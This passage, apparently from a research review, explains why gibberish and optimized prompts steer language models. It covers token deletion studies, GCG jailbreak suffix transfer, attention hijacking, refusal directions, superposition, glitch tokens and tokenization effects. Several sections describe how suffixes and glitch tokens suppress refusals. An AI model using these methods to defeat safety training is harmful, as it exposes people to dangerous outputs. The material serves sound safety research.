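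One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies", followed by some fragments, and ended in "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." Another contained "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model wrote a line from a film review. In both cases the last token leads naturally into the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the gibberish prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last prompt token and the first output token is typically about as common as pairs in real text.

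To find out which tokens mattered, Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, and those lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. Across all prompts, about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. Punctuation, digits, code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained. They could almost never remove the last token without changing the continuation.

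They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. Some tokens were fillers, which could be replaced by many unrelated tokens but couldn't be deleted. Others were keywords, which had only a few substitutes, often with related meanings. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The median token had only 15 substitutes that left the output unchanged, so most of these prompts are fragile even though parts of them make sense.

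Some replacements changed the output sensibly. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Such examples are unusual, since only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In 59% of those cases, the new output word was closer in meaning to the replacement token than the old output word was. The new word was closer to the original token in 48% of cases, so the tendency is real but weak.

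The order of the tokens in the prompts matters too. After a full shuffle, the overlap with the original continuation was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.06 when the last token stayed in place. One reason may be that shuffling breaks up words that consist of several tokens. The prompts also had some natural order. Where a pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in the Pile in either order, the order used in the prompt was the more common one 60.5% of the time.

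The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from applying the same tests to the original Wikipedia passages. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in these passages, on average, without changing the continuation. The remaining tokens often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list. The last token was again the most important, some of the others were keywords or fillers, and shuffling was just as destructive. The model seems to respond partly to the same kinds of cues in real text as in gibberish.

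These results also suggest that unnatural text might have an advantage because a search can use nearly every token for control, while fluent text needs many tokens for grammar and for details that don't affect the output. After the deletions, the 39-token Wikipedia passages still had about 15 tokens. The gibberish prompts had about eight left and produced the same continuations. This comparison is rough because deletion alone doesn't find the shortest possible fluent prompt.

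These results may not extend to every kind of steering. The continuations were the model's own, so it was already likely to produce them. Forcing an arbitrary sentence or overcoming a refusal may require cues that are less natural. The results also varied across models. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, only 27% of the gibberish prompts could lose even one token, compared with 92% of the natural passages.

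The prompts could still contain meaningful keywords despite the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found in Llama 2. If about one token in five is unnecessary, deleting a random token should break a prompt about 80% of the time, which is not far from what they measured. A string can therefore break easily even if the model uses most of its tokens in familiar ways.

### Gibberish that carries information

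If models process gibberish much as they process ordinary text, they should be able to use facts conveyed by a strange string. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this with 100 short statements about things that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers searched for an unnatural version of each statement, then asked the models about it in plain English.

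The search began with the words of the original statement, shuffled, with some exclamation marks inserted. It then swapped tokens to make two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, more likely to recover the original when asked to translate the string. This objective is a token-forcing loss with the original statement as the chosen output. One statement said that a company called EcoGardens had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. The resulting string kept the name and several other words, but it also contained "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", a German word for packing material, neither of which was in the starting text.

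The table gives the share of correct answers on five models that the search hadn't used.

| Model | Natural text | Shuffled words with symbols | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% |

Shuffled text is the most important comparison here because the starting strings already contained every word of the statement. Models could answer more than half of the questions from those words alone, and the search closed about 60% of the remaining gap to natural text. On 100 easy arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 88% with natural text, 27% with shuffled text and 54% with unnatural text. Finding a keyword helps less in these problems because the model has to match each number to what it describes.

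Duan and colleagues also trained models on unnatural text. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, shortened the instructions and replaced them with unnatural versions, and left the answers in plain English. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models with models trained on the natural instructions. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

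That is less surprising than it sounds, because models learn a lot from the answers alone. On a broader set of tests, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7% after training with natural instructions, 54.7% with unnatural ones and 51.6% with none. Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5%, 60.5% and 58.2% in the same three conditions. Only Llama 3 70B did much worse without instructions, scoring 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%. The models did learn something useful from the unnatural instructions, but less than the near tie with natural ones suggests.

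A more serious objection is that these strings may have little in common with attack strings. Each began as the words of a real sentence, and the search favored versions that preserved its content. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the final strings still contain words from the original sentence and that performance was much worse when they excluded those words. An ordinary attack starts from exclamation marks and doesn't have to preserve any content. The experiments by Duan and colleagues show that a model can extract learned signals from text that looks like gibberish, but not that every successful attack string contains such signals.

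Unnatural sequences evidently also contain useful patterns that models can learn but don't fully pick up from natural text. When Duan and colleagues trained models on unnatural arithmetic problems, the models averaged 31.8% accuracy on new unnatural problems, compared with 20.6% after training on natural ones.

### Harmless styles and refusals

Attack strings might also work by triggering an ordinary behavior that happens to interfere with refusing. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for suffixes that encode a writing style. They took answers to harmless requests, had a language model rewrite them as poems or structured lists of points, and filtered out anything harmful. For each style, they then searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer in that style.

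On Llama 2 7B, both suffixes worked about equally well on new harmless requests. By manual count, 87.2% of the answers with one suffix were poetic, and 86.8% of the answers with the other were structured. But when the suffixes were added to 520 harmful requests, the model complied with none of them with the poetic suffix and 67.8% with the structured one, even though the search used no harmful examples.

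The poetic suffix should also have weakened refusals if being off-distribution were enough to defeat safety training. The difference suggests that the content of the signal matters. Refusals may rarely take the form of a detailed list, so a strong cue for that format could make a refusal less likely, whereas a model can easily refuse in verse. Zhao and colleagues' results don't establish this explanation, but they show that a suffix can weaken refusals through a pattern found entirely in harmless text.

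The results for Mistral 7B are harder to interpret. The model complied with 66.8% of harmful requests with the poetic suffix and 88.3% with the structured one, but Maddula found that a version of Mistral 7B complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix. It is also unclear how many answers used the structured format, because GPT-4 recognized it in 38.4% of them and a manual count found it in 88.6%.

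Zhao and colleagues then reversed the experiment and searched for suffixes using harmful requests and answers. When added to harmless requests, some of these suffixes also gave the answers a recognizable style. One made the answers look like basic programming, and another made them repeat phrases. Both were sequences of unrestricted embeddings rather than real tokens. Other suffixes produced no visible style, so the link between attacks and ordinary habits holds for some strings but perhaps not for all.

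### Do the strings work on other models?

Nakkiran's experiment with images suggests testing whether a string that works on one model also works on others. It should often transfer if it exploits patterns in the training data, but usually fail if it exploits an accident in the first model. The triggers found by Wallace and colleagues transferred to other models in every task they tried. However, classifiers for the same task are often trained on the same dataset, so they are especially likely to share its artifacts.

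The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimized on open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They took three of Zou and colleagues' best combinations of source models, optimized three suffixes on each, and tested the suffixes on 25 requests. Because some models give harmful answers without any attack, they measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers.

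Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some worked on Guanaco 7B, Koala 7B and MPT-7B, but the average increase was close to zero on all six models trained with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. These six included versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

The two studies disagree mostly about which models to include. Meade and colleagues followed the original procedure on a set of models that Zou and colleagues had also tested, and obtained similar success rates. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Strings can transfer widely among models with weak safety training and still fail on models with stronger training.

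A suffix's failure to transfer doesn't always mean that two models have learned different signals. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised that model's share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes optimized jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 produced no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues ran their searches for about 1,730 rounds on average, more than three times as many as Zou and colleagues, so short searches are unlikely to explain these results. If a suffix barely works on the model it was optimized on, we can learn little about why gibberish works from its failure on other models.

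Meade and colleagues also tested BEAST and AutoDAN, which produce readable attacks, and found that these transferred inconsistently too, with especially poor results on models trained with preference optimization. Fluent text contains patterns that models learned from real writing, so poor transfer can't show that gibberish lacks them. Attacks may transfer poorly because models process words similarly but differ in what makes them refuse.

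Transfer is easier to find when there is no refusal to overcome. Duan and colleagues' strings helped five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o. Rakotonirina and colleagues also cite an example in which several models were more likely to explain how stars form after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after a plain question about the creation of new stars. The string contains "cation of stars", which is close to "creation of stars".

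They also cite a 2023 study of prompts for retrieving facts. The gibberish prompts that transferred best to other models contained more English words and depended less on word order. This is consistent with English words carrying signals that many models share, while much of the rest of the prompt, including its exact order, is fitted to a single model.

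## What happens inside a model when an unnatural sequence works?

Testing a string on other models gives only indirect evidence of how one model processes it. Researchers can study an open model more directly by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and changing some of them to see whether the output changes.

If unnatural sequences work through patterns learned from real text, a model should process them mostly with the same parts it uses for ordinary language. If they work because training did not constrain the model's behavior on them, they may activate parts of the model that ordinary text rarely does, or familiar parts in unusual combinations. The search-space explanation is compatible with both outcomes, since it concerns the number of available strings and not how the model processes them.

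Every input passes through the same layers, so none can take a completely separate route. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each position with thousands of units that respond to particular patterns. The question is how much ordinary and unnatural prompts rely on the same units and the same attention.

### Different prompts activate different units

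Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared three types of prompt on two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote the first type, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where [X] is the place and the model supplies [Y]. AutoPrompt found the second type, which used five tokens, such as "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" for the same task. The third type consisted of five vectors chosen by a search that didn't have to match them to real tokens.

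| Model | Measure | Human prompts | AutoPrompt | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Correct answers | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| OPT-350m | Perplexity | 600 | 40,900 | – |
| OPT-1.3b | Correct answers | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| OPT-1.3b | Perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |

For each prompt, Kervadec and colleagues listed the feed-forward units that were active for more than 20% of the places, people or things it asked about. To compare two prompts, they divided the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. If two prompts each activate 100 units and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%. The overlap averaged 33% to 66% between prompts of the same type and 13% to 26% between prompts of different types. The overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model.

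Simple classifiers could also distinguish any two types using the activations in any layer, even on tasks that weren't in their training data. They needed less than 1% of the units.

Kervadec and colleagues looked for the words in Wikipedia that most activated the distinctive units. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "noticed", "these" and "why". In OPT-350m, many of the words that activated AutoPrompt's units came from code, such as "iterator" and "filename". The researchers tentatively conclude that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

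That conclusion rests on only four units in each model that qualified as typical of AutoPrompt. To qualify, a unit also had to be rarely active for the other two prompt types, so the method could not have found units that natural and unnatural prompts share. Moreover, the model learned from real text to respond to code terms. The result fits the non-robust-feature explanation almost as well as the untrained-region explanation.

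Low overlap may also matter less than it seems. Pairs of human prompts that activated more of the same units also tended to produce the same answers (a correlation of 0.60 in OPT-1.3b), as did pairs of AutoPrompt prompts (0.61). When a human prompt was paired with an AutoPrompt prompt, the correlation was only 0.13. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the two types may reach the same answer in different ways. Another possibility is that only a few units retrieve the fact and the rest respond to irrelevant details of the prompt. Two prompts could then use the same few units and still have a low overall overlap.

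Kervadec and colleagues tested whether AutoPrompt needs a trained model by running it on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The resulting prompts scored 0% in nearly all cases. We can't learn much about unnatural text from this, because an untrained model has no facts to retrieve and would fail with natural prompts too.

### Telling prompts apart isn't enough

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended this work to 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model with a whole-word vocabulary on children's stories. For each natural prompt, they used GCG to find an unnatural one that made the model's usual continuations about as likely as the natural prompt did. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", GCG found a string that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and also contained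 "Tom".

The most influential tokens were mainly punctuation and nouns in both optimized and natural prompts. A clearer difference was that the optimized prompts contained tokens that were rarer in the training data. Their tokens also occurred at more even frequencies. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, natural prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.80 and optimized ones 0.93. For the story model, the scores were 0.71 and 0.90. That model's tokens are whole words, so word fragments can't explain its result.

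Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search may favor rare tokens because the model has not trained enough on them, which could give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possibility is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will pick many of them. Comparing the optimized prompts with random strings of tokens could help distinguish these explanations.

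Classifiers could tell optimized prompts from natural ones very accurately using just a few of the models' activations at the last token. They did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, so they were apparently detecting something more specific than gibberish.

A detectable difference in a model's activations does not necessarily steer its behavior. If someone types a question in capital letters, a classifier could probably detect the capitals in the activations, but the model might find the answer the same way it would without them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about refusals and describes two tests of whether a signal causes a behavior. The first removes the signal and checks whether the behavior stops, and the second adds the signal and checks whether the behavior starts.

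Melamed and colleagues ran a test of the first kind. They set the most informative activations to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. If the optimized prompts depended on a special route marked by these activations, zeroing them should have disrupted those prompts much more than natural ones. In most layers, it disrupted both about equally. The exceptions were mostly in the first and last layers of some models. Zeroing these activations had a larger effect than zeroing random ones, so they mattered, but for ordinary text as well as optimized prompts.

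This is evidence against a separate route, at least in small models, so it favors the non-robust-feature explanation. However, the activations that differed most may have been large ones that the model needs for any text. The test could also have missed a route that depends on many small differences.

Melamed and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its unnatural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged in the last few. The final agreement is expected, because the search selected prompts that produce matching output. The divergence in the middle suggests that the model arrives at that output in partly different ways for the two prompts.

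### Close to the target in meaning

An unnatural sequence could also work by putting the model in much the same state as a meaningful text would. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked for this in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They started with a gibberish trigger that Wallace and colleagues had optimized to produce racist text. The model's last layer represents each token as 768 numbers, which Subhash and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each text. They then reduced these averages to between 3 and 250 dimensions with UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data.

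The trigger and its close variants were near the racist text that the search had targeted, and near other racist text that it hadn't. They were further from random sentences, sentences about climate change and positive sentences about ethnic groups. This pattern held for four measures of distance.

Two other triggers, meant to promote the flat-Earth theory and opposition to vaccines, were also near their target texts. But they were near sentences arguing the opposite too, and the model sometimes produced text that defended vaccines or described the Earth as round. These triggers seem to have conveyed the topic better than the opinion. We might expect this failure if a string works by evoking a topic.

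The result is weak evidence for the non-robust-feature explanation. The triggers contained words related to their topics, which could account for much of the similarity. A language model's last layer also largely reflects what it is about to write, so a trigger that leads to racist output should look similar there to other text that does the same. The study covered only three main triggers, and Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the number of dimensions may give an incomplete picture.

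### How a suffix dominates the start of the answer

More direct evidence comes from changing how information flows through the model during a jailbreak. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activations at the last of these tokens.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single harmful request, and tested each one on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

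The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens before the reply, and nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally stopped them. Even when the researchers started the reply with a phrase of agreement, blocking attention to the fixed tokens usually stopped the attack, so the suffix did more than make the model begin with "Sure".

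The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Together, both experiments are fairly good evidence that the connection helps cause attacks to succeed.

To measure how strongly the suffix affects these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last one, $Y$, into contributions from different parts of the prompt. The dominance of a part $T$ is

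$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

where $Y_T$ is that part's contribution. The scores for all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (3, 0) and the request contributes (1, 1). The total is (4, 1), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/17, or 0.71, and the request has 5/17, or 0.29.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than one and a half times as dominant as the other suffixes in the comparison, which included random characters and words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. Successful GCG suffixes also left the harmful request with very little influence, so when the model starts to reply, its attention output mostly reflects the suffix instead of the request it should refuse.

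Suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two in layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. The relationship remained when the researchers counted only attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success. But the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

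Finally, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the effect. At the fixed tokens, they found the 1% of contributions from the user's message that received the most attention and cut them to a tenth of their size. They tested this on GCG prompts for three models.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General knowledge test before | General knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
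| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Most attacks stopped working, but the models lost at most one percentage point on the general knowledge test. Ordinary prompts evidently depend much less on these very strong contributions.

These results fit two explanations. The suffixes work through attention, which every prompt uses, and act on the positions that normally determine how the reply begins. The non-robust-feature explanation would predict this if the suffixes exaggerate cues that the model learned to follow. But ordinary prompts rarely dominate these positions so strongly, so safety training may never have taught the model to take the request into account when other text does. That would support the untrained-region explanation, although unfamiliarity alone can't explain the effect, because random suffixes didn't dominate these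 positions.

The study can't show that gibberish is more dominant than fluent text. All the highly dominant suffixes were both unnatural and optimized, while the readable ones were written by hand or without a search for the best wording. An optimized fluent suffix might dominate just as much. If it did, dominance would explain how suffix attacks work but not why unnatural ones have an advantage. Ben-Tov and colleagues also mainly measured how much the suffix contributes and left open what that contribution represents.

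### The refusal signal

Part of the answer may come from research on how models refuse. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction in the activations. To find such a direction, researchers subtract the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

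If $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length 1, replacing each activation vector $x$ with $x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$ removes the direction. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later research has complicated this finding. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions with the same main effect. Strengthening any of them makes the model refuse more often, though the refusals differ in style. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, suggest from small experiments that the signal extends across many layers and token positions.

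*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares how unnatural and readable attacks affect these directions. It tests a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse through several directions, so that an attack would have to suppress all of them. GCG, the unnatural attack, weakened each of the five measured directions by 10–15%. The readable attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, weakened the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%.

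Gibberish and readable text therefore both act on signals that the model uses to refuse ordinary harmful requests, which is evidence that they share a mechanism. GCG's smaller effect could mean that it relies more on something else, or that the attack was weak against this model. The researchers had trained the model to resist such attacks, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary models.

A model may still understand a request when its refusal signal is weakened. According to *Minionese*, research from 2025 found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction intact. This fits the safety-training version of the untrained-region explanation, in which the model understands the request but doesn't refuse it. It also fits the non-robust-feature explanation, since a suffix could suppress the refusal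 signal by imitating cues from harmless text.

Refusal directions can't explain how gibberish makes a model write about a moth. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, provide some evidence that strange strings can produce other effects through the parts of a model that process ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined triggers for languages such as French and German. Many of the attention heads (separate parts of attention within a layer) that responded to a trigger also helped to process ordinary text in that language. But training had deliberately linked those triggers to the languages, while a search has to find a string that works without that training. The result therefore shows only that a trigger can use these existing parts of the model.

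### Overlapping features

Some pieces of the strings that work have no obvious connection with the output. Superposition could explain how they help. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In two dimensions, for instance, three features can't all be at right angles to each other.

Suppose that the directions of two features are

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

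The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ both have length 1, and their overlap is $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.6$. If an input activates only the first feature, with a strength of 1, the model's internal state is (1, 0). The reading for the second feature should be 0, but it is 0.6. A threshold of, say, 0.7 can filter out this false reading. If another input activates the first feature with a strength of 2, the false reading is 1.2, which exceeds the threshold, so the model responds as if the second feature were present.

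With more features, the overlaps can be much smaller. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, and the sum is the interference from other features. If twenty other features each have a strength of 0.5 and overlap with the target by 0.1, each adds 0.05 to the target's reading, for a total of 1.0. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference usually stays small. An attacker can look for inputs that activate many features that overlap with the target.

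*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this idea in toy models that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often in the training data, the models stored more features and became easier to attack. For one type of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training the models on attacks also reduced superposition, and in the pair the researchers examined closely, it roughly halved the average overlap.

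Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a realistic network, so the researchers studied the image classifier ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. An attack that took several gradient steps activated 2.8 times as many features in the last part of the network as ordinary images did, while a weaker one-step attack activated hardly any more than ordinary images. This evidence depends on how well sparse autoencoders reveal superposition, and the researchers could not change the amount of superposition to see whether vulnerability changed.

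*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives which attacks should work best if they exploit these overlaps. In a simple classifier that stored six classes in two dimensions, the attacks found by gradient search had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 to the predicted attacks. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, it could keep the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

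The same account may also explain why some attacks transfer between models. When the training data forced different models to arrange their features in almost the same way, 98% of attacks on one model also worked on another, compared with only 5% when the data allowed any arrangement.

The results for realistic image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of a ten-class classifier and varied the layer's width. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps predicted quite well how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

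But the wider classifier was hardly any safer. Its accuracy under attack was 13.8%, compared with 11.5% for the narrowest classifier, even though average overlap between classes had fallen from 0.61 to 0.12. The attacks must have exploited something other than overlap in that layer, perhaps overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim it is necessary.

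Neither study attacked a language model, but overlap is unavoidable in at least one part of these models. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using an internal state of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens can't all be at right angles to each other. An input that raises the score of one token will usually raise or lower the scores of others.

Superposition could help unnatural sequences work in a way that fits three of the explanations at once. The overlapping features come from real text, as in the non-robust-feature explanation. Training has to keep interference small only for combinations that occur in the data, so unusual combinations remain uncontrolled, as in the untrained-region explanation. And a search that ignores grammar can try far more combinations. To test this directly, one could check whether the seemingly irrelevant tokens in a successful string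 activate features that overlap with those for the chosen output, and whether removing that overlap stops the string from working.

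## How much is due to the way text is cut into tokens?

The tokenization explanation is that unnatural sequences steer models more easily because they contain rare tokens and unusual splits of text. If this is right, unnatural sequences made of common tokens, split in the usual way, should steer a model little better than fluent text, and the gap should shrink in models that read single bytes or characters.

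### How a token can go almost unused

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. If "t" and "h" are the most common neighbours, "th" becomes a token, and "th" and "e" may later combine into "the". The process repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

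*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how this procedure creates tokens that a model barely learns. Each merge leaves its parts in the vocabulary, even when they have no further use. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", left over from building "TheNitromeFan". Text with the full name uses the longer token, so the fragment hardly ever occurs on its own.

Developers also tend to build the vocabulary from a smaller body of text than the one they train the model on, and the two may not match. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B take their vocabularies from the same tokenizer, built from the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, which also trained on the Pile, and 178 in OLMo, which trained on other data.

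Researchers often call these glitch tokens, because a model may respond to them with nonsense or be unable to repeat them. To find them, Land and Bartolo used the output vectors from which a model computes each token's logit. A token that never occurs in training is never the right answer, so training pushes its vector in the same direction as those of other absent tokens. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of some tokens that they knew to be unused and measured how far each token's vector $E_i$ pointed away from that average, $u$:

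$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A value near 0 marks a token as suspicious. For models that have separate embeddings for reading tokens, they used the length of the embedding instead, since the embedding of a token absent from the training data stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. They then took the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. On OLMo, this shortlist contained more than 90% of the tokens that failed when they tested the whole vocabulary.

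Confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The last column of the table, calculated from Land and Bartolo's counts, gives the chance that 20 tokens drawn at random include at least one confirmed under-trained token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share | Chance of one in 20 random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
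| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 | 1.35% | 24% |

The counts leave out tokens for incomplete characters and tokens that no typed text can produce, so the true shares are somewhat higher. Even so, a search on Llama 2 7B would seldom come across an under-trained token by chance, yet Cherepanova and Zou used 20-token strings to make this model output 40% of the Wikipedia sentences they tested. A search could still favor under-trained tokens, and Geiping and colleagues did find glitch tokens in some of their optimized strings, so it also matters how much effect a glitch token has when one is present.

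### Repairing glitch tokens

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a repair method that provides a good test, because it changes the tokens without changing the text. It replaces each glitch token with more familiar tokens that spell the same characters. One of the paper's examples is "fortawesome", which is a single token. A model that received this token described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the text had a space in the middle.

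Tang and colleagues use a much broader definition than Land and Bartolo. They count a token as a glitch if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters, which is true of 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in their ten models. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since models are often bad at counting letters. After the repair, 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests.

The researchers then inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after. The letters were identical both times, so most of the unsafe answers depended on how the tokenizer encoded the inserted string. This is fairly strong evidence that tokenization can weaken refusals.

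The repair had a far smaller effect on ordinary text. When Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in normal passages, the repair reduced the average surprise of those tokens by only 3.8%. A glitch token can evidently disrupt a refusal, but it usually changes little about what comes next, and forcing a particular sentence about a moth takes much more specific control.

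### One text, many splits

A text of $n$ characters has $n-1$ places where a tokenizer could cut it. At each one it either cuts or doesn't, which allows up to $2^{n-1}$ splits if every piece is in the vocabulary. The word "cat" has two such places and four splits:

- cat
- c + at
- ca + t
- c + a + t

A 40-character sentence can be split into tokens in up to $2^{39}$ ways, or about 550 billion. The actual number is smaller because most long pieces aren't tokens, but it still grows exponentially with length. Models are trained almost entirely on the standard split. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary.

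Models handle the other splits rather well. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested three small models on 15 multiple-choice questions, sampling 128 splits at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance. In a larger test, *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three chat models' scores on nonstandard and standard splits across 20 benchmarks.

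| Model | Performance kept with random splits | Performance kept with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some tasks even became easier. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of large numbers from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, Llama 3.1's accuracy at adding and subtracting them rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A model can therefore perform better with a token sequence unlike anything in its training data than with the standard one.

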